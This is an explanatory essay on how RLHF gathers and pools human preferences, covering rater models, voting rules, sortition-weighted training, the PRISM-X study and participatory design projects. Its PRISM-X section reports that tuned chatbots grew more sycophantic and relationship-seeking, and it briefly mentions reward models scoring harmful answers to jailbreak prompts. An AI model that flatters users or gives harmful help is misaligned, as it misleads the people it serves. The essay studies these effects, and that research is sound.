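The rewards and the van come from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, who report that in earlier research regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The difference between the two could matter a great deal for an agent that books a whole trip, but it hardly matters for a chatbot that receives feedback on one answer at a time, because there are no later steps to consider.

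When luck is involved, a rater's answer might also reflect a third model, change in expected return, which counts the rewards in the clip plus the improvement in the agent's prospects by the end. Someone might buy a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, and win. Partial return and change in expected return both favour buying the ticket, because they count the profit the buyer actually made. Regret favours not buying it, because the buyer could expect to win only $1 on average.

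### Leading raters to follow the formula

Developers usually try to find a formula that fits people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the reverse and looked for ways to make people's answers fit a formula. They taught participants the rewards of the delivery game, so everyone had the same objective, then had them compare clips. They ran three studies:

- In the first, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. Between 39 and 43 people took part in each condition. Both displays moved people's choices towards the corresponding formula, and the rewards learned from those choices generally led to good driving more often.
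- In the second, the researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret. Both groups followed their formula more closely than an untrained group of ten. The learned rewards improved for regret but got worse for partial return.
- In the third, only the question changed. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered which path had better immediate outcomes, and nine answered which reflected better decision-making. The question about outcomes shifted choices towards partial return, but the shift towards regret was too small to distinguish from chance. Both questions led to better learned rewards.

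Displaying the true partial return or regret requires a known reward, so developers can't use this method when they are trying to learn the reward. Training people is more practical but tiring. After training on the delivery game, people were tested on a new spaceship game. Those trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret followed the regret formula no better than untrained people did. Untrained people already answered largely by regret, so training had less room to change their answers.

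Wording can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the delivery game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw people towards judging paths by change in expected return, but the clearest effect was to draw them towards regret. All the studies of training and wording had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, up to 50 from the same person. The results are therefore less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

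One objection is that a developer who trains raters to follow her formula is shaping the data she wants to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their objective into answers, not the objective itself. This is convincing in the delivery game, where participants learned the objective from the instructions, but less so for raters who form their preferences while answering. Asking them which of two medical answers has better immediate outcomes, for example, may lead them to overlook later harm that they would otherwise have cared about.

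Training raters can directly improve the fit between their answers and the formula, so a better fit doesn't prove success either. The developer could ask people without that training to watch the finished agent and say whether they approve of it.

### Beliefs about the agent and its world

A rater's answer can also depend on what she expects the agent to do next. Suppose a road along a cliff is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −50 if the car falls off, while a longer road is worth 4. The cliff road is better only if the car falls less than one time in ten. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and her answer may train a car that often falls off to take it.

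Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, change the regret model to account for this. They compare each action with what the rater believes the agent will achieve, rather than with what a perfect agent could achieve. In a simulated world with cliffs, they varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. For an agent that moved at random half the time, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but with 10% random moves, labels from the rater who assumed perfect control led to a higher return.

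The researchers then tested people's beliefs with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would prefer caution more strongly about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched neither video. The researchers excluded 113 of the original 259 people for failing quality checks. Their analysis used 46 people per group and counted only answers that people were extremely confident about.

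In an older experiment, raters' feedback also depended on what they had already seen. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog with praise, treats and scolding. They tended to reward a move if the dog had been behaving badly and punish the same move if it had been behaving well. Their feedback seems to have measured improvement over the dog's usual behaviour, whereas many learning algorithms treat it as a measure of the move itself.

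A rater's answer also depends on what the rater believes about the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people, mostly students, help plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. Some were told that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal stayed the same, but the instructions changed what people believed about the ground and therefore their feedback, whether they compared routes, redrew them or placed obstacles to stop the elf. A system that ignored these beliefs could wrongly infer that people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is slippery prefer longer routes.

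The instructions stated outright that edges were safe or dangerous, so some response was to be expected. The study shows that corrections and stop commands are no more immune to such mistaken beliefs than comparisons are, but it doesn't show how often real raters hold them.

### Affordable checks

A developer can detect some of these problems by giving raters a few items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% means 500 extra ratings, which add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge an individual with confidence. If someone gives the same answer to 14 of 20 repeated comparisons, their true consistency could be from about 48% to 85%. The 500 repeats together would measure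 the group's consistency to within about four percentage points. Repeats are therefore better for finding unreliable types of question than for deciding whom to dismiss.

Rewording some items tests for constructed preferences. The two versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" don't, because the second adds a requirement. Giving each version to different raters and comparing the averages needs no extra ratings, but opposite reactions can cancel out. For one pair of PluriHarms prompts about reverse-engineering an app, the average scores were 48 and 49, but 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. So at least some raters need to see both versions, preferably days apart.

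Raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people could call two answers "about the same", and they did so in 148 of the 821 judgements that the researchers kept, or 18%. If the form had forced a choice, many of those judgements might have been nearly random. It also helps to separate "these are equally good" from "I can't tell", because a developer should handle them differently. She can train on a tie by counting it as half a vote for each answer, which pushes their scores together. She should leave out a response from someone who can't judge, because it gives no evidence that the answers are equal. Some raters may use either option to avoid hard comparisons, so she should check whether a few people choose it far more often than others.

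The interface can prevent some errors. When raters must justify a choice, the page can keep both answers visible and mark the recorded choice so that they can notice a mistake. Asking specific questions, such as whether an answer is accurate or clearly written, leaves less room for raters' own definitions than asking whether it is "helpful". Interviews with 10 to 20 raters can reveal definitions that nobody anticipated.

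For agents, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the current version does before they compare its behaviour, and updating the examples as training continues. The examples must be representative. A developer who leaves crashes out of the examples would get bolder preferences, but she would be manipulating her raters rather than informing them. Developers could also ask raters what they expect the agent or its surroundings to do, and correct any mistakes before collecting their answers.

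Outsiders can judge the data only if they know how the developer collected it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and found that current disclosures were too limited for this. Developers could publish the exact questions, the answer options, the raters' training materials and the share of repeated items that received the same answer, all of which they would already have.

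## Combining the judgements of many raters

Even raters who answer carefully and consistently can disagree with one another. Developers usually pool everyone's feedback anyway and train on it as if it came from one person.

Adding raters reduces the effect of errors that they make independently. If answer A is better and each rater has a 70% chance of picking it, a majority of five raters picks it 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. But adding raters doesn't correct a bias they share. If the instructions lead each rater to pick the worse answer 70% of the time, a majority of 25 picks the worse answer about 98% of the time.

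Adding raters doesn't settle real disagreements. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a larger sample only measures that split more precisely. If a developer's recruiting method misses a group, recruiting more people the same way will miss it again.

Another bias arises when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn to score jargon highly on those topics, so a patient who asks about the same topics would get it too. More ratings of this kind don't correct the mistake. The developer has to assign prompts at random, or record who the raters are and have experts and lay people judge answers to some of the same prompts.

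### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and we somehow know how much each answer is worth to them.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40 | 0 | 1.0 | B |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | |

If every rater picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices then puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet B is worth far more on average, because the 60 raters who prefer A value B almost as much, while the 40 who prefer B would get nothing from A. A million raters with the same mix of views would produce the same gap.

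The averages make sense only if everyone's values are on the same scale, so that 0.1 means the same to one rater as to another. Choices can't establish this, because the 60 would still pick A if B were worth 0 to them instead of 0.9. A would then have the higher average, 0.60 to 0.40. A has the higher average whenever the 60 lose more than two-thirds as much from getting B as the 40 lose from getting A.

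A developer could put the values on one scale by setting each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. But with only two options, this gives everyone the same stake, and the average becomes a majority vote. She could instead ask how much people would pay for their favourite, but $10 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Comparing what people stand to gain or lose always requires a judgement about how to put their gains and losses on a common scale, and developers who pool ratings into one reward model make that judgement without stating it.

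### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is the rater's group. It can also be the instructions a rater followed, the day of the week or a momentary lapse of judgement.

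One example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on its users' choices teaches it to mention the grant less often. This spares most users a minor annoyance but could leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

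Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another output:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of outputs is compared equally often, and that the model can give each output any score. Under those conditions, training adjusts the scores until each output's predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking outputs by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

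The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. Suppose the developer adds a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which everyone considers slightly worse than B. The 60 now rank the answers A, B, copy, and the 40 rank them B, copy, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70%, because it beats A 40% of the time and the copy every time. B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

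This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. The correction makes the scores much less sensitive to near-copies, but someone still has to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

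Real reward models also can't set each output's score independently, because they score all outputs with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the other. Training finds the weights that best fit the whole dataset, and those weights may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

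Pooling works well in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each output independently. Ordinary slips of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but views of the Pell Grant don't, because they vary much more than views of a typical sentence about deadlines.

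### How much value comparisons can lose

No method can always recover the average from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average the trained policy achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. In the example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6.

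They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, and that each rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward gap equal to β times the difference between the two answers' values to that rater. A larger β makes choices less random. If β is 5, a rater who values A at 0.1 more than B picks it 62% of the time, and one who values it at 1 more picks it 99% of the time. The randomness is useful because it makes choices reflect how much people care. With β at 5 in the example, the 60 would often pick B and the 40 would hardly ever pick A, so B would win 62% of all comparisons. A wins most comparisons only when β passes about 16, at which point the 60 pick it more than five times out of six. Raters who choose less randomly can therefore produce a worse result.

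Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. When β is 5, that limit is about 2.5, so even the best method can leave people with only about 40% of the value they could have had. For RLHF without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β.

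An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any rival policy's. It achieves the lower limit of about β/2, but this guarantee covers only the worst case. If everyone in the example picks their favourite, Nash learning chooses A too. The mathematicians also constructed the worst-case populations themselves, so these results don't show how much value real systems lose.

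Asking each rater for more comparisons doesn't lower the limit for RLHF or Nash learning, because neither uses information about who gave which answer. Methods that do use it can learn much more. For example, if A and B each win half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or raters may be split into two opposed camps. When asked again, indifferent people would repeat their first answer about half the time, while members of the camps would nearly always repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of preference exist and how common each is. A developer could then optimise the average result, the result for the worst-off group or something in between.

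Other theorists have extended this work. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) analyses voters who rank all the options. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for a guarantee that would protect many overlapping groups at once, since a good average can hide a heavy loss for one group.

### What the alternatives optimise

The alternatives to an ordinary pooled reward model differ in their aims and in the data they need. The last column shows which option each method selects in the example, assuming that everyone picks their favourite and that any method that needs the raters' values has estimated them correctly.

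| Method | What it optimises | Data it needs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | Share of comparisons won | Anonymous comparisons | A |
| Distributional reward model, used cautiously | Value to those who like an answer least | Anonymous comparisons of many outputs | B |
| Worst-off group | Value to the group that gets least | Several comparisons from each identified rater | B |
| Individual reward models | Value to each user | Many comparisons from each user | A for the 60, B for the 40 |
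| Majority vote | Number of people who prefer the winner | Votes on the same outputs | A |
| Reweighted pool | Share of comparisons won in a chosen population | Raters' demographic details and population figures | A, unless people like the 40 are a majority of that population |

**Distributional reward models.** Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each output instead of a single score. One version gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices with

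P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can estimate the spread because a divisive answer behaves differently from a mediocre one. A mediocre answer beats bad answers and loses to good ones, while a divisive answer wins and loses some comparisons against both.

They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include the standard a rater applied, so the standard is hidden context. The researchers gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher. An ordinary model did so 52% of the time when trained on the helpfulness data, 4% when trained on the harmlessness data and 25%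 when trained on both.

A distributional model trained on both sets detected the conflict. Differences between outputs explained 53% of the variation in its predicted values, compared with 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of predicted values, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard. In the best version, the rate of preferring harmful answers fell from 32% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness stayed at 66%. They tested only the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained on them. Scoring by the bottom 1% also nearly gives a small minority a veto, which may be right for instructions on making weapons but not for jokes.

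**The worst-off group.** Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit several reward models without being told which group each rater belongs to. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which model best explains the choices and refitting the models accordingly. It then trains the policy π that does best for whichever group u it serves worst:

maximise over π: the smallest, over all groups u, of average reward_u(π)

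They also prove that a single reward model must serve some groups badly, and that the harm tends to be greater for smaller groups with more distinctive preferences. In one test, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

Protecting the worst-off group can make everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99 people value A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, while one person values A at 0.30 and B at 0.31. If the algorithm treats that person as a group, it chooses B, and 99 people lose 0.6 each so that one person gains 0.01. The result also depends on how many groups the developer looks for and whether the groups' rewards are on the same scale.

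**Individual reward models.** If each user can have a different answer, there may be no need to compromise. Few users provide enough data to train a model from scratch, so developers usually assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of a few shared components:

reward for user i = w_i1 r₁ + w_i2 r₂ + … + w_iK r_K

The developer learns the components from everyone's data, then has to learn only the weights for each new user. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers this way could reinforce users' existing views and narrow what they read. Tailoring also can't settle questions that affect other people, such as whether the chatbot should help someone harass a neighbour.

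### Voting rules and who votes

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose a voting rule openly, since pooling already amounts to using one. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
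| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest win, A's over B, which leaves B in first place.

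Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each option beats. Here each option beats one other, so all three tie. Nash learning would instead vary its answer. I calculate from these majorities that it would give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, 9%.

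Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine people who rank the options B, C, A falsely put C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22 and their favourite, B, wins with 24. If all nine do this, A, their last choice, wins with 29 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive, because a reward model also follows the Borda count. A paid rater has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

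No voting rule avoids all of these problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that the ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. The Borda count violates it, as the misspelled copy showed. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should relax this requirement and choose among the many rules that remain. Most of these rules need several people to judge the same outputs, but many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. Developers also need a way to apply the results to prompts that nobody voted on.

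Reweighting can help when some groups are underrepresented among the raters, as long as the pool includes some of their members. A voting rule can't correct for missing people. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's raters have high incomes, compared with 50% of the students it is meant to serve. The developer can give each high-income rater a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each low-income rater a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. With 1,000 raters, the weighted results are about as precise as those from 640 equally weighted ones, because 200 people carry half the total weight. Reweighting still doesn't measure how strongly raters feel about their choices.

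Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas that organisers of citizens' assemblies often use to choose members. They applied it to 1,394 raters from PRISM, the collection of ratings from 75 countries described earlier. The lottery picked a panel of 145 people whose age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status roughly matched those of American adults. They trained one model, the "hard panel", only on the panel's ratings, and another, the "soft panel", on everyone's ratings, with each rater weighted by their chance of being picked.

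The researchers compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers. Using only a tenth of the data, the hard panel's model won 61.8% of the time against a model trained on all the raters equally. It won 57.6% of the time against a model trained on PRISM's own representative American sample. The soft panel's model won only 52.0% of the time against the equally weighted model. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

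Better representation probably doesn't explain most of the hard panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could pick, so the two models should have done about equally well if representation were the main cause. The two models trained on small datasets both beat the two trained on all the data, which suggests that the amount of data or repetition mattered. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the equally weighted model. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the small-data models' training so that their parameters changed no more than the others' did. A model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters would provide a more direct test, but the main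 comparison doesn't include one.

The hard panel was also a single draw from the lottery, and only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American study. The soft panel's gain is better evidence for the effect of reweighting, but it is small, at two percentage points, and no person judged any of the answers.

### PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested pooled and individual training on the people who had supplied the data. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

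- a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- the same model tuned on everyone's ratings together with a short code for each user, which it learned from that user's own ratings;
- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a description of the participant in its prompt, based on demographic details alone or also on a summary of their PRISM data.

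Participants held four sets of conversations, one each on anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the base model |
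|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled tuning provided about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual tuning added another 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Its lead over pooled tuning in first choices was borderline significant, and its lead in the final rankings was not significant. Participants said they would pay $0.43 a week more for the individually tuned model than for the base model, and $0.33 more for the pooled one, though no money changed hands.

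This agrees with Chen, Zheng and Zhu's finding that personal information barely improved predictions of PRISM ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or the pooled model may have already adapted to individuals through their prompts. Participants wrote their own messages in both studies, so if people who ask about religion tend to like a certain style, a pooled model can learn to use that style for religious questions.

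The poor result for personalised prompting may be weak evidence about the products people use today, because the researchers used small open models and did not optimise the prompts. The prompted models also wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the tuned ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick an answer by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, prompting was no longer significantly worse than the base model in first choices or rankings. The pooled model also lost much of its advantage, while the individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the base model.

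Tuning also changed how the models treated people. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, and the tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for giving specific rather than generic answers. After adjustment for length, each extra point of specificity went with a participant rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. People from 52 countries can apparently share a taste for flattery, and pooling their ratings strengthens such a shared bias instead of cancelling it out. The study measured only immediate reactions, so it doesn't show whether the flattery harmed anyone.

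### Simulated raters

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details and self-descriptions, and had it rank the four models as that person would. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models.

The researchers used the Kendall correlation, or tau, to measure agreement. As a benchmark, they compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings in the same session.

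| Compared with the participant's ranking | Tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant, compared with about 79% for the participant's own ratings. Yet both versions came close to the overall ranking of the models. The version that held its own conversations got the whole order right, while the one that read the real conversations swapped the two tuned models. The results combine 1,855 sets of rankings, so errors in different directions largely cancel out, even if each simulated ranking is barely better than a guess.

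Combining many ratings does not remove errors that the raters make in the same direction. When GPT-4o simulated users and held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias did not favour any one model, but it would have decided the result otherwise. The simulated users also discussed a narrower range of subjects, avoided topics such as abortion and flattered the models far more than real people did. A thousand simulated users based on one language model are therefore much less varied than a thousand people. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but a developer would still need to check them against real users before relying on them to represent a minority's views.

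### More raters or more answers from each

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons and wants to know what share of people prefer one style of answer to another. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information about the population than answers from different people. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent answers that would be equally precise:

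effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number from each rater, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same rater. If ρ is 0.1, then 500 raters who give 20 answers each provide as much information as about 3,400 independent answers, while 5,000 raters who give two each provide as much as about 9,100.

Asking for a second answer therefore reduces precision only slightly, and it can show whether a split comes from indecision or from opposing groups. For a general-purpose chatbot, having many raters give a few answers each seems better, as long as the developer records which answers came from the same person and uses a training method that accounts for this. If she suspects that a small group has a lot at stake, she should recruit extra members of that group and, when she needs an overall figure, weight their answers down to the group's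 share of the population.

Collecting many answers from each person is worthwhile when the system can treat users differently and their tastes differ. PRISM participants had given about 46 ratings each, mostly on unrelated topics, and tuning to each individual with those ratings gained only 1.5 points. Comparisons chosen to show how people's tastes differ, such as a blunt and a gentle answer to the same question, would probably reveal more than another 46 ratings on arbitrary topics.

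Neither approach would have made the tuned models in PRISM-X less sycophantic, because people favoured flattery in their immediate ratings. Correcting that would require judgements made later, such as whether the advice had helped.

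## Bringing users and affected people into the design

A developer who pools ratings decides whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Participatory design gives some of these decisions to the people who will use a system or be affected by it. It grew out of projects in 1970s Scandinavia in which trade unions helped design the computer systems their members would use at work.

Participatory projects differ mainly in how much the participants may decide. Suppose a company invites travellers to help design its booking agent. It could let them:

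- answer its questions, such as which of two itineraries is better;
- write criteria, such as a rule that the agent must ask before booking a change of airports;
- choose the questions, so that wheelchair users, for example, could have the company study how the agent checks hotel rooms for access rather than how it trades price against time;
- approve or reject the finished agent.

Ordinary raters only answer questions, but users and affected people can have more say in a design. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe a scale of participation that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the design. They reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that most projects stayed near the consulting end.

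### A food charity's algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) went further by having donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff design an algorithm for allocating donated food. The project worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food to organisations that feed people. The nearest organisation is not always the neediest, so someone has to decide which one gets each donation.

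Participants compared pairs of possible recipients for a donation, which differed in factors such as distance and local poverty, and a program fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. The researchers then showed them how the models worked and let them pick the one that represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

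Seeing the model let participants reject a wrong account of their preferences, which people who rate chatbot answers almost never get to do. The participants were confident that their models reflected their beliefs. The researchers also report that the combined algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had, and that the process exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. The comparison used past donations, so it doesn't show how actual deliveries would have changed.

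This approach suits decisions that depend on a few measurable factors. Nobody could inspect a model of their preferences for every possible chatbot answer, so language model projects have mostly collected written principles or judgements of sample answers.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had members of the public write principles for a language model, a process described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model, rather than a human rater, judges which of two answers better follows a principle from a written list called the constitution.

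The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website for large-group discussions, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

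The researchers moderated the list down to 275 statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil. For example, they dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no means of doing so. A developer of agents that can send email might have to let people vote on that statement.

The researchers then needed to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

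score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Group A had 708 people and group B had 386, although these published figures total more than the number of participants. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 96% of group A and 68% of group B agree, overall support is still about 86%, but the score is only 0.65. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so only the evenly supported statement would get in.

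They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, with a comparatively large drop for disability. The two models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

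Raters found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model was 22 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was barely statistically significant. The paper labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is a little uncertain which model did better on harmlessness.

The public model was two or three percentage points worse at reproducing Americans' answers to opinion polls, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong political views without wanting a chatbot to express them, so a model that follows the public's wishes won't necessarily express the public's views.

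Because only the constitutions differed, the new one probably caused most of the change in bias. But the researchers compared only one model of each kind, so chance differences in training could account for part of the change. The comparison also doesn't show that public involvement was necessary, since Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by adding principles on disability themselves. To test this, the researchers could have had staff revise the standard constitution without seeing the public's statements, then trained a third model on the revised version.

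In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research as the source.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than propose rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where the best answer is debatable. For each request, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, rated ready-made criteria and could add their own. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Everyone had to read English but could write in their own language. They did not review OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

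OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the model had already learned from human preferences during training. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If people agreed with those rankings nearly as often, little of the agreement would be due to the Model Spec.

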